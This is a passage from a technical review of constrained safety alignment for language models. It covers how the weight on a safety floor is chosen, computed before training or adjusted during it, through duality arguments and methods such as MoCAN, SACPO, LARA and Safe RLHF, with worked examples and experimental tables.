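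The weight is the rate at which the best J falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor from 0 to 0.1 lowers the best J by about 0.15, close to the 0.146 that a slope of 1.458 implies. A model that always refuses gives a rough upper limit on the weight. It exceeds the floor by 1 and has a J of −1.61, so the weight can be at most 0.93 + 1.61, or about 2.5.

The unsafe response still has a 34% chance because refusals offset it in the average safety score. The same theory covers a limit on the unsafe rate, which avoids this problem. If a safe response scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, a weight of about 3.49 brings the unsafe share down to 10%, with an average reward of 0.92. In this example, at least, cutting unsafe responses from 34% to 10% lowers reward much less than meeting the first floor did.

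### A floor with no room above it

If the developer raises the floor on average safety to 1, only a model that always refuses can meet it. No model can exceed it, so strict feasibility fails.

No finite weight produces constant refusal. The formula multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so any response the reference model sometimes gives still has a positive probability at every finite weight. A floor of 0.99 requires a weight of about 6.0, a floor of 0.999 requires about 8.3, and each additional nine adds about 2.3. The duality gap is still zero in the limit, since the upper bound falls towards −1.61, the J of constant refusal.

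The same problem affects any requirement that something must *never* happen. In the phone example, a floor on every response gave the full answer a probability of exactly 0. With a weighted sum, that probability only approaches 0. A developer who wants a finite weight can allow a small rate of unsafe responses, as long as some policy has a lower rate, or can remove unsafe responses by another method.

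If the floor is higher than any policy can reach, such as 1.2 here, the upper bound falls without limit as the weight grows. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, note that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning, because it often means that the constraint can't be satisfied. With several floors, strict feasibility requires a single policy that exceeds all of them.

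### Choices that can't be mixed

The argument for a zero gap depends on mixtures, and it fails when the developer must choose a single point. Ramirez and colleagues show this with one number x between 0 and π/2. If cos x is the loss of performance, sin x is the harm, and harm may be at most 0.6, then the best choice is x = arcsin 0.6, where the harm is 0.6 and the loss is 0.8.

Putting a fixed weight c on harm means minimising cos x + c sin x. This sum is concave between 0 and π/2, so its minimum is at one of those ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where harm is 1 and the loss is 0; if c is above 1, it is at 0, where harm is 0 and the loss is 1. At c = 1, both ends give the same value. The Lagrange multiplier at the best choice within the limit is 0.75, but using it as the weight gives x = π/2, which exceeds the harm limit.

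Picking π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4 keeps average harm at 0.6 and lowers average loss to 0.4, half the loss at the best single point. Optimising over weights also gives 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.4 if the developer must choose one x and zero if the developer may choose at random.

The random choice produces harm of 1 in 60% of cases, however, so it helps only if the limit applies to average harm.

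Ramirez and colleagues conclude that fixed weights are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, partly because deep learning problems are rarely convex. The convexity argument is weaker for language models, whose outputs are already probabilities, than for a single number x. Their evidence from training is also less clear-cut than the cosine example. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave at least 75%. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight in between. Their other objection, that each trial weight requires a full training run, doesn't depend on convexity.

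### When the right weight leaves a tie

Even with a zero gap, the right weight may not lead to the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot moves between a base and two areas it must monitor. From the base it can go to either area, and from an area it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each area, and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at the base. The robot can do this by tossing a fair coin at every step, which divides its time equally among the three places.

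Now replace the two requirements with weights. Time at the base is worth 1, and time in the two areas is worth λ₁ and λ₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base and can't give both areas a third.
- If one weight is above 1 and is the larger of the two, the robot stays in that area forever.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every place is worth the same, so every policy ties for best. The coin-tossing robot scores no higher than one that never leaves the first area.

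The duality gap is still zero. At weights of 1, the upper bound is 1 minus two thirds, or one third, which equals the share of time that the best policy spends at the base. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, had proved this in general for discounted rewards, under Slater's condition. Average reward isn't a concave function of a policy when earlier actions affect later situations, so they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Reward is linear in those frequencies, and mixing two sets of achievable frequencies gives another achievable set. The rest of the proof follows the argument about P(b) above.

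The same four researchers wrote both papers. In 2019 they concluded that choosing constraints and choosing weights trace the same Pareto frontier. In 2021 they qualified this, adding that the equivalence determines the best value but not the policy. The best constrained policy always maximises the weighted sum, but policies that break the constraints may maximise it too. They expect such ties to be common because constrained problems often require a policy that chooses at random. Without constraints, there is always a best policy that doesn't, so when the constrained problem requires randomness, the right weights must leave a tie. They propose adjusting the weights continually while the robot operates, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements over time.

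The KL penalty removes this problem. Suppose two different policies tied for the highest value of a weighted sum that includes the penalty. A policy that followed each of them half the time would have the average of their scores before the penalty, but its penalty would be strictly smaller than the average of theirs. It would therefore beat both, so no such tie can exist. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* uses the same property, strict convexity, to show that the constrained problem has only one solution.

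The three-response example shows the difference. Without a KL penalty, a weight below 1 always selects the full answer, a weight above 1 always selects the refusal, and a weight of exactly 1 leaves all three tied. With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly, and the weight for a floor of 0 is

$$\lambda^* = 1 + \frac{\beta}{2}\ln 2.5$$

A weak penalty still leaves a near tie. If β is 0.01, the right weight is 1.005, but a weight of 0.95 gives an average safety of −1.00 and a weight of 1.05 gives 0.99, so a developer trying round numbers would probably miss it. This matters in practice because penalties can be weak, as in Bai and colleagues' work, although the effect also depends on the scale of the scores and on how closely reward and safety oppose each other.

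### Networks that can't represent every policy

A real model can produce only the policies its parameters allow. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their probabilities, so the mixing argument no longer applies directly. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) likewise notes that the KL penalty makes the problem strongly concave over probability distributions, but that the problem isn't convex in a model's parameters.

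Paternain and colleagues prove that the loss is small if the network can come close to every policy, and they illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The researchers limited the agent by grouping squares and making it follow the same rule throughout each group. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. They also caution that networks used for control often can't imitate every distribution because they output only the mean and variance of an action. That caution applies less to language models, which output a separate probability for every possible next token.

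Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, extend the result to language models with a KL penalty. They measure the network's limits by the parametrisation gap, ν. They assume that for any policy, some setting of the parameters comes within ν of it on every prompt, both in the sum of the absolute differences in probability and in the difference in KL divergence from the reference model. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, uses the same assumption and points out that if ν is zero, the duality gap is zero even though the problem isn't convex in the parameters.

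For a single floor, the bound of Zhang and colleagues on the network's duality gap is

$$0 \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{net}}^* - P_{\mathrm{net}}^* \;\le\; \big(M + \beta + M\lambda_{\nu}\big)\,\nu$$

P\*_net is the best J that the network can achieve while meeting the floor, and D\*_net is the lowest upper bound that any weight gives. M is the largest absolute value of the reward or of the safety score measured from the floor, and λ_ν is the weight that an ideal model would need if the floor were higher by Mν. The network must also be able to exceed the floor by more than Mν. This condition is stronger than strict feasibility and leaves room for the error in imitating an ideal policy.

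The network's best weight λ_net may differ from the ideal model's weight λ\*, by at most

$$|\lambda_{\mathrm{net}} - \lambda^*| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\mu}\,\big(M + \beta + M\lambda_{\mathrm{net}}\big)\,\nu}$$

Here μ is the curvature of the dual function at λ\*. With one floor, μ is the average variance of the safety score divided by β. The bound assumes that μ is above zero and that λ_net lies in the region around λ\* where the dual function has that much curvature. If safety scores barely vary among the model's responses, μ is small and the weight is hard to determine precisely.

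The square root makes the second bound loose even when ν is small. In the three-response example, where M is 2, β is 1 and μ is about 0.68, suppose ν is 0.01, so the network can imitate any policy very closely. The duality gap is then at most about 0.06, but the second bound only places the network's best weight between about 1.07 and 1.91. For an ideal model, weights in that range correspond to an average safety from −0.26 to 0.29. Halving the possible error in the weight requires a network with a quarter of the parametrisation gap.

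Zhang and colleagues also bound the error in safety, under the further assumption that some policy exceeds several slightly shifted floors. The network's average safety differs from the ideal model's by at most order √ν, whether the developer uses the ideal model's weight or the network's own. With the ideal model's weight and the numbers above, the difference could be as large as 0.28. A network tuned for a floor of 0 could therefore have an average safety of −0.28, barely better than the reference model's −0.30. Such worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic, and the true error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network meets the floor.

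It also does not establish that ν is small. Zhang and colleagues expect ν to be small because large transformers can in principle approximate any function from one sequence to another, and because developers keep tuned models close to the reference model. But the assumption applies to every policy, including those very far from the reference model. In their experiments, they also trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that can represent fewer policies than the whole network.

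A more serious limitation is that the theorems describe the network that maximises the weighted objective, which training may not find. An extended version allows for inexact training and random error during the search for the weight, but its final guarantee still applies only to the exact maximiser at the chosen weight.

The scores may be wrong as well. Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal model tuned on estimated scores loses J in proportion to the error in the reward, and falls short of the floor by at most an amount proportional to the error in the safety score. Their result requires the truly best policy to meet the floor under the estimated scores too. They measure the errors on pairs of responses from the reference model. If β is small, tuning can make a rare response common, so an error in scoring that response may matter a lot after tuning even if it hardly affects the measured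 error.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how far off the ideal weight can be. They tuned Alpaca-7B with weights calculated for an ideal model, and measured how much average safety rose on test prompts:

| Required gain in safety | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with the ideal model's weight | 0.4 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| Gain when CAID corrects the weight between rounds of training | 3.5 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 11.4 |

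With the ideal model's weight, the tuned model fell well short of the two lower requirements, came close to the third and exceeded the highest. The experiment doesn't separate the possible causes, which include the limits of the adapters, imperfect training and sampling error in the weight. But CAID, the paper's algorithm for adjusting the weight, met all four requirements with the same kind of adapters, so the adapters alone can't explain the shortfalls.

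## Computing the weight before training

A developer can find the right weight without any training, and then needs only one training run. The dual function is an average over the reference model's own responses, so a developer can estimate it at every weight from one stored set of scored responses. Huang and colleagues use this in two methods, MoCAN for developers who have a reward model and a safety scorer, and PeCAN for those who have only preference labels.

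### How MoCAN works

MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization) starts from the reference model, a set of prompts, the two scorers, the KL penalty β and a required gain in safety b. The developer then does the following:

1. Sample K responses from the reference model for each of N prompts, and store the reward r and safety score g of each.
2. Average g over all the samples to estimate the reference model's safety, and add b to get an absolute floor. Let h be a response's safety score minus that floor.
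3. Find the weight λ ≥ 0 that minimises the estimated dual function:

$$\hat{D}(\lambda) = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{nk} + \lambda\, h_{nk}}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

4. Take pairs of responses, score each response with r + λg, and mark one of each pair as preferred.
5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The pairs in step 4 can come from the reference model or from an existing dataset, in which case MoCAN ignores the human labels. MoCAN chooses the preferred response in each pair at random, using the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the two combined scores. The choice has to be random because DPO estimates the size of the difference between two responses from how often one is preferred. If the response with the higher score were always preferred, the data would imply an infinitely large difference.

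Step 3 is easy because, as mentioned earlier, the slope of the dual function is the expected safety minus the floor. To see why, suppose the weight rises slightly. The value of the weighted objective changes because safety above the floor now counts for more, and also because the best policy shifts. For a small change the second effect vanishes, since the policy was already at a maximum, where small shifts leave the value unchanged. The first effect remains, and its size per unit of weight is the average safety minus the floor. Differentiating the formula gives the same answer:

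$$D'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[h\, e^{(r+\lambda h)/\beta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r+\lambda h)/\beta}\right]}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[h]$$

The fraction is an average of h over the reference model's responses, weighted by the factors that turn the reference model into the ideal tuned model π_λ. With stored samples, the developer gives each response to a prompt a share proportional to exp((r + λg)/β) and averages the safety scores using those shares. This average is the predicted safety of a model tuned with weight λ.

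If the predicted safety at a weight of 0 already meets the floor, the answer is 0. Otherwise, bisection can find the weight, raising it when the prediction is below the floor and lowering it when the prediction is above. This works because a larger weight never lowers the predicted safety. The stored scores don't depend on b or β, so trying another floor only requires repeating this short calculation on the same scores.

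### PeCAN and preference labels

PeCAN (preference-based constrained alignment via dualization) needs pairs of responses that people have labelled twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. The developer first tunes two models with DPO, π_r on the helpfulness labels and π_g on the safety labels. If training works perfectly, each model contains its own scorer, because the exact solution can be turned around:

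$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_g(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = g(x,y) - \beta \ln Z_g(x)$$

The left side can be computed from just the probabilities that two models give to a response. It differs from the safety score by an amount that depends only on the prompt. As explained earlier, such a shift affects an absolute floor but not a required gain, so PeCAN can't work with an absolute floor. The rest of the method is the same as MoCAN, with log-probability ratios in place of scores.

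PeCAN involves three training runs for one safety requirement, although the first two models work for any requirement. A developer can also use existing tuned models if their KL penalties are known.

In tests with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the first two models. On test pairs, the log-probability ratios were less accurate than the scoring models at estimating how likely people were to prefer one response over the other. Huang and colleagues did not check whether PeCAN met its safety requirements.

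### Predicted and achieved safety

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues used Alpaca-7B and 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. They scored all 128,000 responses with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They then chose eight required safety gains, computed a weight for each, tuned one model per weight with β at 0.1, and measured each model's gain in average safety on test prompts.

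| Weight | Predicted gain | Achieved gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The first requirement is negative, so it allows the model to become less safe than the reference model. Six of the eight predictions fall inside the interval, the last one at its edge, and the other two models were safer than predicted. This is impressive accuracy for a calculation done before training. For the three strictest requirements, though, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, so a developer who needs a firm minimum should probably set the requirement slightly above it.

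In the experiment described above, Zhang, Li and colleagues had much less success with such weights on the same model. It isn't clear why the two experiments' results differ so much, and the good match in the table may depend on details of the training.

The same safety scorer computed the weight and measured the result, so the table tests the calculation and the training but not whether the scorer is accurate. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, larger weights still gave safer and less helpful models. MoCAN's models were safer than equally helpful models from the other methods compared, which included Safe RLHF and DPO on one kind of label.

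Each model took about 15 hours to train on a single GPU. An earlier constrained method reportedly took 20 hours on a more powerful GPU, so the researchers estimated a saving of at least 25%. Developers probably save more when choosing the minimum safety requirement, because they can compare the predicted safety of many weights before training any model.

### Errors in the scoring models

Suppose the scorers are imperfect, and write ĝ for the estimated safety score. Huang and colleagues measure its error on pairs of responses from the reference model:

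$$\varepsilon_g^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\,[g(x,y_1) - \hat{g}(x,y_1)] - [g(x,y_0) - \hat{g}(x,y_0)]\,\big)^2\Big]$$

Only errors in the *difference* between two responses count, so a scorer that is 3 points too generous to every answer has no error at all. The theorem about proportional losses that came up earlier has explicit constants. If π̂ is the ideal model tuned on the estimated scores, its true gain in safety falls short of b by at most

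$$\frac{\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt{2}}\left(1 + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\hat{\pi}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]}\right)$$

The square root is 1 if tuning changes nothing and grows as the tuned model moves away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the tuned model gives it half the time. The allowed shortfall is then about 4.3 times ε_g. If the scorer overrates that one answer by 2 points and is otherwise perfect, ε_g is only 0.28, because the answer rarely appears in pairs from the reference model. But the estimated safety gain is too high by 0.98, which is within the bound of 1.20.

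The reward model's error doesn't appear in this bound but has a separate one, on the loss in J, the reward minus the KL penalty. If the reward model overrates harmful answers, the computed weight is too high. But training uses the same inflated rewards, so the ideal tuned model still meets the floor and loses only performance. If the safety scorer overrates harmful answers, the floor looks easier to meet than it is, the computed weight is too low, and the tuned model is less safe than its score indicates.

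### When safe answers are rare in the samples

The computed weight also depends on the number of samples. Huang and colleagues found that it stabilized at about 600 prompts, as long as the required gain was reasonably large. The number of responses per prompt was a bigger concern, because with fewer than about 100 the weight came out too high, especially for strict requirements.

Suppose every prompt has one unsafe answer, with reward 2 and safety −1, and one safe answer, with reward 0 and safety 1. The reference model gives the safe answer 1% of the time, β is 1, and average safety must be at least 0. The right weight is then 3.30, which makes both answers equally likely.

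When the weight is estimated from 20 responses per prompt, about 82% of the prompts have no safe answer among their samples, and no weight can favour an answer that wasn't sampled. The predicted average safety never rises above −0.64, however large the weight, so the floor looks impossible to meet. With 128 responses per prompt, 28% of the prompts still have no safe answer, and the estimated weight rises to 3.62 to compensate for them on the other prompts. A model tuned with that weight gives the safe answer 66% of the time, which is more than the floor requires, and its average reward drops from 1.0 to about 0.7. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the new ones lack safe samples too.

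*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026, proves a bound on the error in the weight, with a separate term for each of the two sources of error. The first term shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of prompts. The second shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of responses per prompt, and doesn't depend on N. Its constant contains an exponential of the largest possible combined score divided by β, and in the example above, with a search over weights up to 5, it exceeds 700 billion. So a developer can use the bound to identify which kind of sample is missing, but not to decide how many to collect.

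The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, LARA, minimises the same dual function and then uses the weight to choose among a frozen model's responses. For a version of Llama-3.2-3B and 20 responses per prompt, a series of rising floors gave these weights:

| Safety floor | Weight | Average safety of the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 3.50 | 0.07 | 3.64 |
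| 3.75 | 0.27 | 3.89 |
| 4.00 | 0.61 | 4.13 |
| 4.25 | 1.66 | 4.38 |
| 4.50 | 17.37 | 4.52 |
| 5.00 | none | |

Raising the floor from 4.25 to 4.50 increases the weight tenfold but average safety by only 0.14. At that point the method is already choosing nearly the safest response on each list. This is a limit for LARA, which can return only what the model has written. If a developer plans to tune the model, however, such a jump in the weight may mean either that the floor is out of reach or only that the samples contain too few safe answers. Counting the prompts that have at least one safe response would help to tell which.

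### Tuning for one aim at a time

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, split the training into two steps. Their method, SACPO, relies on a property of the exponential in the exact solution:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r + \lambda g}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{g}{\beta/\lambda}\right)$$

Tuning the reference model for reward with a KL penalty of β applies the first factor, and tuning the result for safety with a penalty of β/λ applies the second. A developer can therefore tune for reward, then use that model as the new reference model and tune it for safety. In theory, this gives the same result as tuning for both at once, and the order of the two steps doesn't matter.

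The two steps can use different prompts and different kinds of labels, such as pairs for helpfulness and single good-or-bad judgements for safety. The developer can also start from a model someone else has already tuned to be helpful. Like MoCAN, the method assumes that training finds the exact solution at each step.

SACPO starts from a minimum safety requirement but doesn't compute the weight that meets it. Wachi and colleagues call this an unresolved issue and try a range of values for β/λ instead. Their P-SACPO method avoids a training run for each value. The developer tunes one model for reward alone and another with a deliberately excessive safety weight, then averages their parameters in different proportions. Averaging the models' log-probabilities, with a share q for the safer one, would give exactly the ideal model for q times the excessive weight. Averaging parameters only approximates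 that, so the developer still has to measure the safety of each mixture.

In the SACPO experiments on Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Two versions of SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both measures, and changing β/λ shifted the balance between them. Some results didn't match the theory. Reversing the order of the steps gave noticeably worse results at one setting, and a version that used single judgements for the safety step did much worse than one that used pairs. The researchers suspect imperfect training in the first case but have no firm explanation for either.

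They also bound the loss of performance and the shortfall in safety in terms of errors in the scores and in the weight. Both bounds grow exponentially with twice the combined error divided by β. With β at 0.1, a combined error of 0.5 gives a factor of about 22,000, so the bounds are not very informative about any real model. But the bounds do suggest that errors in the weight do more harm when the KL penalty is weak.

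### Putting the trade-off into the labels

SafeDPO needs no weight, because it treats an unsafe response as if its reward were minus infinity. Kim and colleagues build this into the preference pairs, as described earlier, so the method needs no reward or safety model. They used it on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and report that it works better than just removing pairs whose preferred response is unsafe.

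SafeDPO can target only one requirement, that every response be safe. A developer can't set a different one, such as an average of 5 or an unsafe rate of 2%. In practice, the optional margin Δ between safe and unsafe answers works somewhat like the weight, since a larger margin pushes the model further towards safety, but the developer has to find a good value by trial. In theory the margin changes nothing, because the ideal model already puts an infinite gap in log-probability between the two kinds of answer. It has an effect only because real training stops long before that.

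Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, fold both aims into one label for each pair of answers. Their method, BFPO, needs to know which answer is more helpful and whether each is safe. It then sets a target for how strongly the model should favour the more helpful one:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
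| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

If both answers are unsafe, the model learns to favour the less helpful one, since detailed instructions for something harmful are worse than vague ones. The researchers prove that training on such targets is equivalent to RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term. The constants set the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in advance, and BFPO sets no minimum safety requirement.

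They tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 30,000 helpfulness examples and 30,000 safety examples:

| Method | Helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3 | 76.7 |
| DPO, both kinds of data | 14.7 | 49.0 |
| IPO, both kinds of data | 13.2 | 74.1 |
| BFPO, both kinds of data | 13.3 | 77.2 |

Compared with DPO on the same mixture, BFPO gains 28 points of harmlessness and loses little helpfulness. Most of that gain may not come from the combined label. IPO, a variant of DPO that also trains towards a finite target with a squared loss, comes within about 3 points of BFPO's harmlessness without the combined label. With the constant that separates the two unsafe cases set to zero, mixing the data at random instead of drawing equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples raised helpfulness from 12.8 to 15.6 and lowered harmlessness from 76.0 to 74.5. The balance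 therefore still has to be set by hand, through the sampling of the data instead of the weight.

### Setting the weight when the model answers

A developer can also leave the model untuned and apply the weight each time it answers. In its simplest form, LARA samples 20 responses and returns the one with the highest r + λg. This method does target a stated floor on average safety across prompts. Estimating the weight took 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Because users' prompts may differ from the calibration prompts, LARA repeats the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which takes about two minutes, and uses a weight near the top of the resulting range. Using a high weight is probably one reason average safety in the earlier table is usually about 0.13 above the floor.

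The paper treats the weight as exact for methods that choose among whole responses. That would be strictly true if LARA drew each response with the probability the exact solution gives it. LARA instead picks the highest-scoring of 20 responses, which only approximates this. Its choice also doesn't depend on β, although the computed weight does. The paper warns against choosing from fewer responses than the calibration used for each prompt.

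In tests on 1,024 prompts with learned scorers as judges, this version of LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model untuned, though Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, changing the weight made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o mini tends to merge the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned scorers. That is plausible, but the learned scorers may also be picking up differences that matter little to a reader.

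Other versions adjust the probability of each token as the model writes. In these versions the weight is only a rule of thumb, because the exact adjustment would require summing over every way the response could continue. Most of them were less helpful than the untuned model.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) computes a new weight at every token. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one aim and sets minimum levels for the others. It assumes that people often want some qualities to be good enough rather than as high as possible. To choose the minimum for harmlessness, the researchers sampled responses from an open 7-billion-parameter model and grouped them by score. GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 is a reasonable floor for that scorer.

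At each token, SITAlign samples continuations to estimate the final scores, then finds the weight from a quadratic approximation of the dual function around a weight of 0. The approximation is fast, but it can be far off when the right weight is large. In the earlier example with three responses, the same kind of approximation gives a weight of 2.68 instead of 1.46, which would raise average safety to 0.67 when the floor is 0. The floor also applies at every step of every response, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. On prompts from the Safe RLHF project, SITAlign met its harmlessness threshold and beat the leading method based on fixed weights by 22.3% in the share of answers GPT-4 rated at least as helpful.

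With any of these methods, a developer can change the safety floor without retraining, which suits a product whose users need different levels of safety. But every answer takes extra compute. Writing 20 responses and keeping one is a tax of 1,900% by Leike's measure, so for a heavily used model, a single training run with a precomputed weight is likely to take much less compute overall.

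## Adjusting the weight during training

A weight computed in advance is right for an ideal model, but a real network trained with it may turn out more or less safe than planned. The developer can instead measure the model's safety during training and adjust the weight accordingly, without having to predict how the network will respond to a given weight. This is difficult because the weight and the model keep changing in response to each other.

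### The update rule

Every so often during training, the developer scores a batch of the model's responses for safety, takes the average, and applies

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(b - \text{measured average safety})\big)$$

The weight goes up when the model's average safety is below the floor and down when it is above, and the step size η controls how far it moves. The maximum keeps the weight from becoming negative, which would reward harm. Researchers call this a primal-dual method because it improves the policy (the primal variable) and the weight (the dual variable) together. Average safety minus the floor is the slope of the dual function, so each update moves the weight downhill on that function. MoCAN's calculation works for the same reason, but it uses predicted safety instead of measured safety.

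In the earlier phone example, with a floor of 5, the right weight is about 0.7. The model starts out tuned on reward alone, and the step size is 0.2. The safety measurements after the first are invented.

| Update | Measured safety | Shortfall | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

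After the second update the weight is already right, but the model has had little training at that weight and is still below the floor. So the weight rises to 0.9, and the model overshoots to 5.5. Some overshoot is hard to avoid with this rule because every shortfall adds to the weight and only excess safety lowers it, so the weight is highest just as the model reaches the floor.

If the weight were 0.1 and measured safety were 6, the formula without the maximum would give −0.1, so the new weight would be 0.

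### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* applied this rule to language models and was, as far as its researchers knew, the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. The 70 annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time when they ranked helpfulness separately and 67% when they ranked safety separately, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less.

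A cost model trained on the harmlessness rankings without the safe-or-unsafe labels classified only 55% of answers correctly, compared with 96% for the first cost model the researchers used in training. Without the labels, they would have had no sensible place to put the floor. They also tried a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the scorer, and it improved harmlessness much less. Pandit and colleagues had more success with a plain classifier on other data, so it's unclear which kind of scorer is better in general.

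The aim in *Safe RLHF* was a floor on every response, which the researchers replaced with a floor on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the former. They estimate average safety with a moving average over recent batches, and they update the logarithm of the weight:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(b - \text{average safety})$$

This keeps the weight above zero and sets no maximum, but small weights change slowly. With α at 0.04 and a shortfall of 5, a weight of 1 rises by 0.22, while a weight of 0.1 rises by only 0.002. If the model becomes unsafe after a long safe period, the weight may take many updates to rise again.

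The algorithm also differs from the textbook version by applying the KL penalty to both the reward and the safety score, then dividing the total by 1 + λ. This is equivalent to tuning on r + λg with a KL coefficient of (1 + λ)β, so a larger λ also keeps the model closer to the reference model.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B and ran the whole procedure three times, with new annotations and new scorers each time. From the second round on, they attacked the latest model themselves and added prompts that had worked.

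| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on average safety | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Starting weight | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Answer pairs with both answers unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |

Part of the decline in the last row comes from easier prompts. Safety prompts that the model had not yet learned to handle fell from 66% of the prompts in the first round to 17% in the third. Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty didn't limit how far the final model could move from Alpaca.

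Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons, the final model's Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses, was higher than Alpaca's by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness according to people, and by 245 and 268 according to GPT-4. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These are large gains, but Alpaca was a weak assistant, and the test prompts came largely from safety datasets and the researchers' own attacks. The results don't show how the model's general abilities changed. Annotation cost around $70,000 and computing equipment about $120,000.

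The researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The weights below 1 and above 2 improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than the adjusted weight did.

In theory, a fixed weight at the right value should lead to the same model, but the seven weights tested leave wide gaps, and the right value may lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The KL penalty may also explain part of the result. The formula for the fixed-weight runs doesn't divide by 1 + λ, so at a weight of 100 the penalty would have had almost no effect. Changing the weight during training may also help in itself, for example by letting the model become safe first and helpful later, but this comparison can't isolate that effect.

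### Why the weight and the model can circle

The overshoot in the phone example would do little harm if it died away, but it may not. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates this with a game in which one side raises a product xy by changing x and the other side lowers it by changing y. The solution is x = y = 0. Suppose both sides start at x = 1 and y = 0 and take steps of 0.5:

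$$(1,\,0) \to (1,\,-0.5) \to (0.75,\,-1) \to (0.25,\,-1.375) \to (-0.44,\,-1.5)$$

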